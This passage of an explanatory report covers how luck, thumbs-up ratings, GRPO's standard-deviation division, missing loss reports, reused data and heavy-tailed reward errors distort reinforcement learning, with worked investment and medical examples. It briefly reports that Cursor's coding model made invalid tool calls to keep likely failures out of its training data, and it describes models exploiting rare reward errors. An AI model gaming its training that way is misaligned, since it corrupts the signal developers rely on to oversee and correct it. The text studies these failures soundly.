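The experiments on user feedback don't isolate the effect of luck, but the mathematics of training predicts much of it. If luck averages zero for every answer and is independent from one result to the next, training moves the model in the right direction on average, though it needs far more data. Luck biases the model when some step between the result and the update treats good and bad luck differently. For example, this happens when a thumbs-up doesn't reflect how much money the user lost.

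### Why noise alone doesn't mislead

Reinforcement learning estimates the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the expected reward fastest. For each sampled answer, the algorithm finds the change that would make that answer more likely and multiplies it by the reward:

update = reward × change that makes this answer more likely

Suppose the reward is q + e, where q is the value of the advice and e is luck. If e averages zero whatever the model answered, its contribution to the update also averages zero. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. Luck still makes the updates more variable, but the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples.

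Suppose a model recommends the chipmaker tip half the time and holding cash the other half. The tip returns 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 6% from luck, and cash earns nothing. The average update favours the tip, but the share falls 47% of the time, and when it falls after the model recommends it, the update makes the tip less likely. Even the average of 100 updates, each with its own luck, makes the tip less likely about 28% of the time. It takes about 1,100 answers for the average to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, compared with four without luck. But training doesn't need every update to be right, because small wrong steps tend to cancel out.

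Timor and colleagues also ask whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy many noisy rewards or fewer accurate ones. The answer depends on how quickly extra spending reduces the noise. If some noise remains however much the developer spends, then under their formula the best choice is to buy as many of the cheapest rewards as possible. Market luck is this kind of noise, because careful record-keeping doesn't make a share's return less random. But the formula leaves out the cost of generating the answers, and it assumes that the noise in each reward is independent, which wouldn't be true of a thousand ratings from the same fortnight.

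In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about yes-or-no rewards. In their theory, if good answers earn the reward more often than bad ones, the good answers eventually take over, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. If bad answers earn it more often, they take over instead. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting some of the rewards, and the model's accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

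A good chipmaker tip makes money 53.3% of the time and a worthless one 50%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. With a perfect reward, the gap would be 100 points. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, a model that started with an even mix of good and worthless tips would at first learn about 30 times more slowly from profits and losses than from a perfect reward.

Noise that slows learning can also leave it incomplete. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for moving the probabilities of its answers away from those of the original model. Training then settles where the added penalty for any further change would outweigh the gain in reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors in a yes-or-no reward shrink the signal by the same gap. If the penalty stays fixed, the model ends up with a lower success rate than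 it would without those errors, however long it trains.

In the simplest version of this trade-off, training multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(gap / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.25 and the model starts at 50%, a perfect reward raises the probability of the good answer to 98%, while a gap of 3.3 points raises it only to 53%.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how often the reward is wrong and correct the updates accordingly. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, where they could compare the rewards with known right answers. Developers training a model to give investment advice have no such answers to show which tips were good, so the error rates would be much harder to estimate.

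### Ratings that ignore the size of a loss

An unbiased result can turn into a biased rating. Consider three pieces of investment advice:

| Advice | Possible results | Average result | Chance of a profit | Chance of beating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (90%) or −20 (10%) | −1.1 | 90% | – |
| B | +2 or −1 (50% each) | +0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| C | +0.9 or −0.5 (50% each) | +0.2 | 50% | 10% |

If users press thumbs-up for any profit, A gets a 90% approval rate and B gets 50%, although A loses money on average and B makes money. Someone who sells insurance against a market crash similarly collects small, steady payments until the crash comes. Even after following A ten times, about 35% of people would never have seen a loss.

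Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training on these ratings would teach the model to give the bad advice, because that advice earns the reward more often. More ratings would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer. The misleading signal is also easier to detect than the true one. By the rough formula for sample size, it would take about eight ratings of each piece of advice to show that A gets more thumbs-ups than B, but about 63 results of each to show that B earns more money.

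B does better when two results are compared side by side. It wins all of the 10% of comparisons in which A loses 20, and half of the 90% in which A gains 1. B wins 55% overall, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would give it a slightly higher score.

The same method fails for C, which makes money on average but beats A only when A suffers its rare large loss. Comparisons leave out the margin, so they can favour either the better or the worse advice, depending on the pattern of results. Using the amount of money as the reward avoids this problem, as long as later training steps preserve the amount.

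### Imitating what succeeded

Many developers use a simpler method than the policy gradient. They collect answers, keep the ones that succeeded and train the model to imitate them. If the model learns this perfectly, Bayes' rule determines how often it will make each choice:

new share = old share × success rate of this choice / overall success rate

Suppose a model recommends A and B equally often, and success means any profit. The overall success rate is 70%, so A's share of recommendations rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 64%, after one round. Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8, and after five rounds A's share reaches 95%. The share of users who make a profit rises from 70% to 88%, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would see steady improvement, while the average result falls from −0.3 to about −1.0.

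*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this problem in a related method. The developer trains a model on past decisions labelled with their eventual results, rather than keeping only the successes, then has it predict the decision that goes with a high result. This turns reinforcement learning into ordinary prediction, and it works well in tasks that involve little chance, such as simulated robots learning to walk.

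In their gambling example, three actions appear equally often in the training data. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. Among the cases that earned exactly 1, two-thirds came from the first action and one-third from the second. A model asked for a result of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though it could earn 1 every time by always taking the first.

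More data wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned how often each action was taken in cases with a result of 1. Those proportions are the wrong basis for choosing an action, because these cases include the gambles that paid off but leave out the ones that didn't. When the model copies the choice to gamble, it can't reproduce the luck that made those gambles pay off.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts cases into groups and labels each case with its group's average result instead of its own. One network assigns the groups so that they help predict the player's actions. A second network is trained to use the groups to predict chance events, such as where the next tile will appear in a puzzle game. The first network is also trained to make those predictions fail, which removes information about luck from the groups. ESPER then trains the model to act on the group averages.

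In the gambling example, ESPER earned the highest possible average, 1, while the standard method averaged −0.02 at best. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 80% of games, compared with less than 60% for the standard method. Training on all 5 million moves instead of 5% of them improved ESPER but not the standard method. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block the right-hand column. Half the training games came from a player who just stacked pieces in that column, so many of the wins in the data were lucky.

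*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example where one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 and another always earns 10. A model asked for 100 chooses the first, which averages 1. The paper also identifies an error in the original proof by Paster and colleagues, who then corrected it. Yang and colleagues point out that two very different strategies can have the same average result, so a model trained on averages may blend them. They propose another way to separate skill from luck.

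For investment advice, ESPER's basic idea would give every recommendation of A the average value, −1.1, whether or not it made money. This requires enough results, including the rare large loss, to estimate the average. It also requires a way to decide which answers count as the same advice, which is harder for a chatbot's free-form text than for moves in a board game.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that training a model to imitate successes can't lower the success rate, if the model imitates them exactly and "success" is what the developer wants. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their mean. With A and B, the rates average 70% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the first round raises the success rate by (0.2 / 0.7)², or about 8%, from 70% to 75.7%.

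In the A and B example, the method therefore increased the chance of a profit, as intended, but that was the wrong goal. Russo argues that when the goal is right, the method's main weakness is excessive caution. For example, if two choices succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

The good chipmaker tip would spread almost as slowly. Its success rate is only 1.07 times that of a worthless tip, so even with unlimited data in each round, the model would need about 46 rounds to go from recommending it 50% of the time to 95%, compared with five rounds for A. Advice that hides its losses can therefore spread through imitation much faster than advice that is slightly better.

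Changing the definition of success can help. If success means gaining more than 1, B succeeds half the time and A never does. If it means losing no more than 5, B always succeeds and A succeeds 90% of the time. But the bar can be set too high. In Russo's example, 99 options average 0.5 but often produce results near 0 or 1, while one reliable option averages 0.9. Raising the bar at first helps the model find the reliable option, but beyond a certain point it favours the volatile ones, because only they often come close to 1.

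Russo also describes a yes-or-no label that preserves the developer's real goal. The developer converts every result to a number from 0 to 1, then uses that number as the probability of marking the result a success. If −20 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 1, a gain of 1 has a 95% chance of counting as a success and a loss of 1 has an 86% chance. A then succeeds 86% of the time and B 93%, so imitation favours B. The model learns slowly because the random labels add noise and the two rates are now close together.

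### Dividing by the standard deviation

A training algorithm can lose the right information even when the reward contains it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, calculates the advantage with the same formula as Sun and colleagues' share-picking model. It subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division keeps updates to a similar size across prompts, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, by Bereket and Leskovec, shows that it also makes models overconfident when they predict chance events.

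They rewarded predictions with the *log score*, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model samples two predictions, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% prediction scores 0.13 points more. If it doesn't, the 70% prediction scores 0.41 points more. On average, the accurate 70% prediction scores 0.03 points more.

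With only two predictions in the group, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between their scores the same size whether or not the event happens. The 80% prediction scores better when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favours 80% over 70%. It would also favour 90% over 80%, and so on towards certainty. The division keeps the direction of the gap but discards its size, as a thumbs-up does with a profit or loss.

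For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec compare the true advantage of a prediction with the average advantage that GRPO calculates:

true advantage = p × (s₁ − m₁) + (1 − p) × (s₀ − m₀)

GRPO's advantage ≈ p × (s₁ − m₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (s₀ − m₀) / σ₀

Here p is the true chance of the event. If the event happens, the prediction's score is s₁, and the group's scores have mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁. If it doesn't happen, these values are s₀, m₀ and σ₀.

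Subtracting the mean score does no harm. The mean includes each prediction's own score, so subtracting it shrinks the average advantage, to three-quarters of its true size in a group of four, but the proportion is the same for every prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation biases the model when σ₁ and σ₀ differ. If the predictions are mostly above 50%, their scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. GRPO then gives too little weight to the cases that would have penalized overconfidence.

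If the group's predictions cluster tightly around the correct 70%, the formula implies that GRPO behaves as though the event had an 84% chance. As the predictions rise, the two standard deviations differ more and the distortion grows. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

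Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". The model could give any probability from 1% to 99%. With GRPO, it learned to answer 99% for categories where "yes" was more likely than not, and 1% for the others. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the model's predictions closely matched the true chances.

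The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real gene experiments. For each question, the model had to give the probability that reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in cells. They tested it on genes whose experiments it hadn't seen in training.

To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with how often the effect occurred. With GRPO, the average gap was 29 percentage points. It was 4 points or less when GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and also with PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't do this division.

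Accuracy was 67% or 68% for every algorithm. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, so changing a 70% prediction to 99% had no effect. A developer who watched only accuracy would miss the problem, but GRPO's average score on held-out questions started to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the predictions would settle, so a developer who stopped at the best score would probably see a smaller error.

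*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that removing the division reduces bias but makes the updates more variable. This seems a good trade when luck dominates results, since more data can reduce the variability but not the bias.

The problem could also affect advice that doesn't state probabilities. Suppose half the answers in a group recommend A and half recommend C, the reward is the money earned, and everyone who follows the same advice gets the same result. A earns more than C 90% of the time and less the other 10%. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each win for A counts as much as each loss, regardless of the amount of money involved. Training therefore favours A, even though C earns 1.3 more on average and the reward included every loss in full.

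### When losers stop responding

Users who lose money may stop using the product, so their results never reach the developer. Suppose the developer of an investment chatbot records the exact amount each user gained or lost. Everyone who follows B reports a result, as does everyone who gains from A. But 80% of users who lose 20 on A leave without reporting it. The average recorded result for A is then

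(0.9 × 1 − 0.02 × 20) / 0.92 = 0.54

A now appears slightly better than B, which averages 0.5. The missing losses raised A's average by 1.64 but didn't change B's, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove the error.

Collecting more reports wouldn't remove this bias either. Timor and colleagues prove that averaging over more samples leaves such bias in the updates unchanged.

A developer who knew that only one in five of these losses was reported could count each reported loss five times, which would bring A's average back to −1.1. But the developer would need to estimate that proportion, perhaps by contacting a random sample of users who had left. The correction also makes training noisier, because it gives a few reports a lot of influence. Collecting results automatically, with the user's permission, would avoid the underreporting for as long as the account stayed connected.

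Cursor's coding model exploited a similar gap when it made invalid tool calls to keep likely failures out of its training data. An investment chatbot's failures could also go missing from its training data, without anything so deliberate, if the people its advice harmed stopped using it.

### Training repeatedly on the same results

Luck averages out only if training keeps receiving new results. Suppose a developer has 25 independent results for the good chipmaker tip and 25 for a worthless tip on an equally volatile share. The worthless tip will have the higher average return about 38% of the time. When it does, every pass over the data pushes the model towards the worthless tip. If each pass used new results, the errors would vary in direction and gradually cancel.

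A developer may reuse results without meaning to by training a reward model on them. The reward model's scores then reflect the luck in last year's results, so advice that happened to do well gets the same inflated score each time the model being trained repeats it. The policy-gradient algorithm receives millions of new scores without any new information about the market.

Reusing data isn't always harmful. Bereket and Leskovec trained their models for 16 passes over the same gene results, about 6,000 questions judging by the reported batch size, and three of the four methods stayed well calibrated on new genes. The large number of separate outcomes probably made it hard for the models to learn the luck in any one of them. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking results on held-out genes, which would have revealed a model that was only memorizing.

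Imitating successes offers some protection because, as Russo points out, repeated training on a fixed set of successful answers moves the model towards a fixed target. With A and B, more passes over the first round's successes would take A's share to 64% and no further. It reaches 95% only if the developer keeps generating new answers from the updated model and selecting from them. But if the fixed set contains few results, the target itself depends on luck.

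### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty, which discourages large changes to a model, can fail to protect against errors in the reward when those errors are *heavy-tailed*. This means that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

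The KL penalty depends on how much the model's overall behaviour changes, so a model can keep the penalty small by leaving nearly all its answers the same and rarely giving one with an enormous mistaken reward. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for x above 1. Errors larger than 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If the model learns to produce them once in a thousand answers, its average reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. With bell-curve errors of the same variance, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5, more than a hundred times as much.

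The model can get the same increase for almost no penalty by aiming for even rarer and larger errors. Its reward is higher, but its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also show that if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, selecting only the highest-scoring answers does no better in the end than picking at random.

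These results apply to errors that recur whenever the model gives the same answer, such as when a reward model consistently overrates a certain phrase. Fresh market luck is different because a model can repeat a lucky answer but can't make the share price jump again. Luck can bias the model when a reward model learns from only a few results and overrates a kind of advice because a rare large gain followed it. The luck then becomes a fixed error in the score, which the model being trained can exploit.

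Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When another language model wrote the answers, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve. The researchers also searched for text that would get extreme scores, but the scores rose only modestly even at very high KL divergence. A reward model trained on market results might behave differently because, as Kwa and colleagues note, financial returns have heavy tails.

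Bell-curve errors can also cause trouble if they are larger for some answers than for others. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, only middling answers have errors in their rewards, and these errors average zero. The highest rewards go mostly to middling answers that got lucky, because no errors raise the rewards of excellent answers. Similarly, selecting the highest-scoring investment tips would favour volatile shares.

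Developers can prevent extreme rewards by *clipping* them, or replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping would give a stock-trading system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. If the developer limits results to between −1 and 1, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0. A looks better than B whenever the limit on losses is below 4.

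Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead propose a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which increases much more when very rare answers become common. In the example above, one version would raise the penalty from 0.013 to 6.9, and targeting rarer errors would raise it further. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, it limited the inflation better than the KL penalty did. It limits how far the model can shift toward lucky answers, but also toward good ones, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

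### How each failure would show up

Most of these failures leave the number that training maximizes looking healthy, so a developer would have to look elsewhere for signs of them.

| Failure | Cause | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The model barely improves | The reward is too weak to overcome a fixed KL penalty | The model stays close to the original, although results keep favouring one kind of advice |
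| The model favours small, frequent gains | A yes-or-no rating or a clipped reward hides large losses | More users make a profit, but the average return falls |
| The model copies lucky gambles | Training selects successes and leaves out failures of the same choice | Returns fall short of those in the examples it imitated |
| Stated probabilities become extreme | GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation | Predictions bunch near 0% and 100%, while accuracy stays the same |
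| Harmful advice looks profitable | Users who lose money stop responding | Ratings rise while fewer users return, and account records look worse than users' reports |
| The model learns old luck | Training reuses a small set of results | Reward rises on old results but not on new ones |
| The model seeks extreme scores | The reward contains heavy-tailed errors | A few answers account for most of the increase in average reward |

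## What goes wrong when the signal comes from patients?

Medical results depend partly on luck, as investment returns do, but they also contain errors that don't average out. Most minor illnesses go away without treatment, people ask for help when they feel worst, and doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Each of these can make advice look better or worse than it is.

### Recovery without treatment

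Suppose 90% of colds clear up within ten days whatever the patient does, and a chatbot's users press thumbs-up if they have recovered by then. A useless remedy would get 90% approval. A harmful one that keeps two more patients in every hundred ill past the tenth day would get 88%, which still looks excellent.

Actual recovery times depend on the illness and on which patients are counted. *Mapping the evidence about the natural history of acute infections* lists seven reviews of placebo-controlled trials in which colds lasted between 3.2 and 10.3 days on average. In *Outcome of upper respiratory tract infections in healthy children*, which followed 314 young children, 76% recovered within a week and 91.8% within two weeks with supportive care only. People who go to a doctor tend to be ill for longer. *Post-consultation acute respiratory tract infection recovery* pools data on 8,607 patients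 with coughs, sore throats and ear infections. Half had recovered completely after 9 days and 90% after 28 days, whether or not they took antibiotics.

Like a rising market, natural recovery doesn't bias training if it raises every answer's score equally. But if "rest and drink fluids" and "take this supplement" both get a thumbs-up from 90% of patients, other influences on ratings, such as whether the answer offers a remedy, will determine which one the model learns to give. A developer who trains the model to imitate every answer with a thumbs-up will also keep 90% of the useless advice in the training data.

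### Asking for help at the worst moment

Symptoms that are unusually bad today will probably be milder next week, a pattern statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Colds also follow a predictable course. *Common Cold Symptoms in Children* found that symptoms were worst in the first day or two. *Incidence, healthcare-seeking behaviours, antibiotic use and natural history of common infection syndromes* found that people with respiratory infections in households in England felt worst between the second and third day. Someone who asks for advice when their symptoms are at their worst will soon feel better after almost any answer.

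Chronic conditions show how this can distort comparisons between treatments. Suppose people with back pain average 5 on a ten-point scale, and their scores in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.5. Then

expected pain next week = 5 + 0.5 × (pain this week − 5)

A chatbot recommends a strong painkiller to people whose pain is at 9 and stretching to people whose pain is at 7. Neither has any effect.

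| Advice | Pain when asking | Expected pain a week later | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Stretching | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Rewarding improvement makes the painkiller look twice as good as stretching, and rewarding low pain at the end of the week makes stretching look better, but both conclusions are wrong.

The second error is *confounding by severity*, in which the severity of an illness affects both the treatment patients get and how well they do afterwards. Comparing people who started with the same level of pain would remove both errors here. But a developer can adjust only for what users report, and many won't describe their symptoms in enough detail.

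### Prescriptions and five-star ratings

Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a good test of what patients reward, because viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work on viruses. *Information leaflet and antibiotic prescribing strategies for acute lower respiratory tract infection* (2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 807 patients to get antibiotics immediately, a prescription to use later, or no offer of antibiotics. Immediate antibiotics changed the average length of the cough by 0.11 days compared with no offer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet 86% of the patients who got them were "very satisfied", compared with 72% of those who got no offer.

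Patients also credited the drug for their recovery. Among those given antibiotics immediately, 75% believed antibiotics were effective, compared with 47% of those not offered them. The treatment made no measurable difference, but getting it left people more convinced that it worked, perhaps partly because a doctor had chosen to prescribe it.

Ratings in ordinary practice show a similar gap. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 online appointments for respiratory infections in the United States. According to WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*, 90% of patients who got an antibiotic gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got another drug and 72% of those who got no prescription. NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) reports that physicians' prescribing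 rates ranged from 19% to 90% and correlated with their satisfaction scores at 0.41. None of the physicians in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction.

Martinez and colleagues didn't assign prescriptions at random, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the patients. Better communication may also narrow the gap. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian et al., 2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits at a company that trained its clinicians to explain why antibiotics weren't needed. Only 14.8% of patients got an antibiotic. Of these, 97.7% gave five stars, compared with 95.6% of those who got another drug, such as a nasal spray, and 92.4% of those who got nothing. Patients rated their visits immediately afterward, so recovery couldn't have influenced the ratings.

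Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences are meaningful. They could affect a model's training even though they may not matter much to a clinician. The gap between an antibiotic and no prescription is 5.3 percentage points, larger than the 3.3 points that separate the good chipmaker tip from a worthless one when the reward is whether the tip made money. By the usual formula, the gap would reach 1.96 standard errors after only about 130 ratings of each kind. A model might therefore learn to favour antibiotics from these ratings sooner than it would learn to pick shares from whether its tips made money.

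Not every study finds a gap in satisfaction. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared delayed prescriptions with immediate ones. Satisfaction was about the same in two of them, but in the third it was 77% with a delayed prescription and 91% with an immediate one. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied and that getting an antibiotic made no overall difference to satisfaction. But patients who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied if they didn't get one.

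This last result suggests that patients reward advice that meets their expectations, which vary from place to place. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared chatbots that handled the same illness differently. Several felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and one called a chatbot "too passive". Training a model on their ratings could teach it to recommend drugs when rest is enough.

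### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a well-known study, raised the possibility that pleasing patients could be dangerous. It used a US survey of 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor. Participants rated how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and gave their health care an overall score from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for health, income, insurance and previous use of care.

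In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. The researchers followed 36,428 of the participants for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of death, with a plausible range of 5% to 53%. Fenton and colleagues suggest that these patients may have received more unnecessary care and suffered its side effects.

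The obvious objection is that seriously ill people get more attention from doctors and appreciate it more. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding people who had both poor health and at least three chronic diseases, and the excess risk rose to 44%. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) also proposed several methodological reasons for the result.

The same team later studied the same question in 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within two years. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) found no link between satisfaction and death when it adjusted only for age, income and other social factors. When it also adjusted for people's self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying, though the link was significant only in women.

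The adjustment could have created that link. If cheerful people overrate both their doctors and their own health, adjusting for self-rated health treats them as healthier than they are, so an ordinary number of deaths looks excessive. Jerant and colleagues likewise suggest that characteristics of the satisfied women may explain the link. Other researchers analysed the 2000–2005 survey data and found that satisfaction was linked only to deaths that medical care couldn't have prevented, which is hard to explain if bad care caused the link.

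Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, measured useless care and patient satisfaction in separate samples, so that an individual's temperament or illness couldn't affect both measures. From one sample's insurance claims, they calculated how much useless care, such as scans for ordinary back pain, the patients of each of 100,743 primary care clinicians received. They took satisfaction ratings from an almost entirely different sample of the same clinicians' patients. They then sorted clinicians into ten groups by the amount of useless care, and average ratings differed between groups by at most 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. The exception was waiting times, which patients rated worse where there was more useless care.

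*Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a research review, also finds that better patient experiences go with better clinical outcomes. So there is little reason to think satisfaction is generally a sign of bad care. The danger is greater when a patient wants a particular treatment that won't help. Doctors may refuse out of professional duty even if it lowers their rating, but a training algorithm will reinforce whatever gets more reward unless the developer adds a safeguard.

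### Can patients recognise accurate answers?

Patient ratings are less useful when patients can't judge medical advice on its content. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians checked the model's answers and classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 300 members of the public, who said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy answers and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

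Participants may have noticed real differences in quality, though. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found the model's answers easier to understand, so the ratings may have reflected the writing as much as the medical content.

More recent experiments suggest that people can often tell good information from bad, but less reliably in some circumstances. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people true and false health claims. Participants generally found the true claims more credible, but they found false claims more credible in a chatbot's answer or a forum post than in a news article.

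Dependence on AI may make patients' ratings even less reliable. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports two experiments in which people trusted accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, but the difference was smaller among those who relied heavily on AI. These people may also use a chatbot most often, in which case they would supply a large share of its ratings.

False statements are also easier to notice than omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored the AI summaries above Google's search results against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content rather than errors. A patient who doesn't know that an answer should have mentioned a warning sign has no reason to rate the answer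 lower.

Citations also did not help to identify the better answers. Summaries without sources scored 40.4%, about the same as those with sources, and accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the text. If users rate answers with citations more highly, training could therefore produce more citations without making the advice more accurate.

### Learning from survival

Developers can avoid patients' opinions by rewarding a recorded outcome such as survival. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, introduced in 2018 to guide sepsis treatment. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but they must also choose doses of intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to recommend these doses. It learned from the records of past intensive care patients, with a reward based on whether they survived.

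*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) says the system demonstrated that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from such records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains how records can suggest a benefit that doesn't exist. The team, which included Komorowski, trained a similar model on 19,275 sepsis patients. Every four hours, the model chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if they died.

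The model tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, which a doctor would have recognised as dangerous. In the records, nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of untreated patients this sick, the model scored a rarely tried option as potentially better than one with a poor record.

The recommendations were also unstable. In one test, the researchers sorted patients into 100 groups by their measurements and had the model learn a treatment for each group. When they repeated the sorting from a different random starting point, only about 26% of the new model's treatments matched the original's.

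To estimate how patients would have fared under the model, Gottesman and colleagues gave each past patient a weight:

weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the model gives this treatment / probability that doctors gave it)

This method, called *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the model would have recommended. But if the model recommends only one treatment at each decision, a patient gets zero weight if the doctor chose differently even once. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, independently at each decision, they would match all 13 recommendations in an average stay for only about 1% of patients.

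Of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with an average of 13. Only 167 patients counted even for an artificial policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice. With 25 patients and the overall mortality rate of 21%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, as large as the fall from 13% to 5%.

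Confounding made the estimates misleading as well as imprecise. Under one version of the method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated because they weren't very ill, so most of them survived.

Researchers have also used a simpler check, which plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the model recommended. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the model appears to be right. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their model, but they found almost the same pattern when they replaced its recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses in the records, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, which doctors give to the patients most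 likely to die.

These tests show that apparent success in such records is weak evidence of benefit, though they don't prove that the AI Clinician's recommendations were bad, because Gottesman and colleagues tested their own model. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation by Oberst and Sontag that demonstrates this error. They hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes from a model as it learned to treat simulated sepsis. Estimates from the records were optimistic, but the model did poorly when it treated the simulated patients.

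The problem persists in later work. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports its model with evidence that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses were close to the model's. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which studies how AI advice affects critical care physicians, also estimates the value of the AI's treatments from past records. But it judges the physicians' choices against experts' ratings of each combination of doses, and those ratings don't depend on whether a particular patient happened to survive.

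### What a randomised trial can fix

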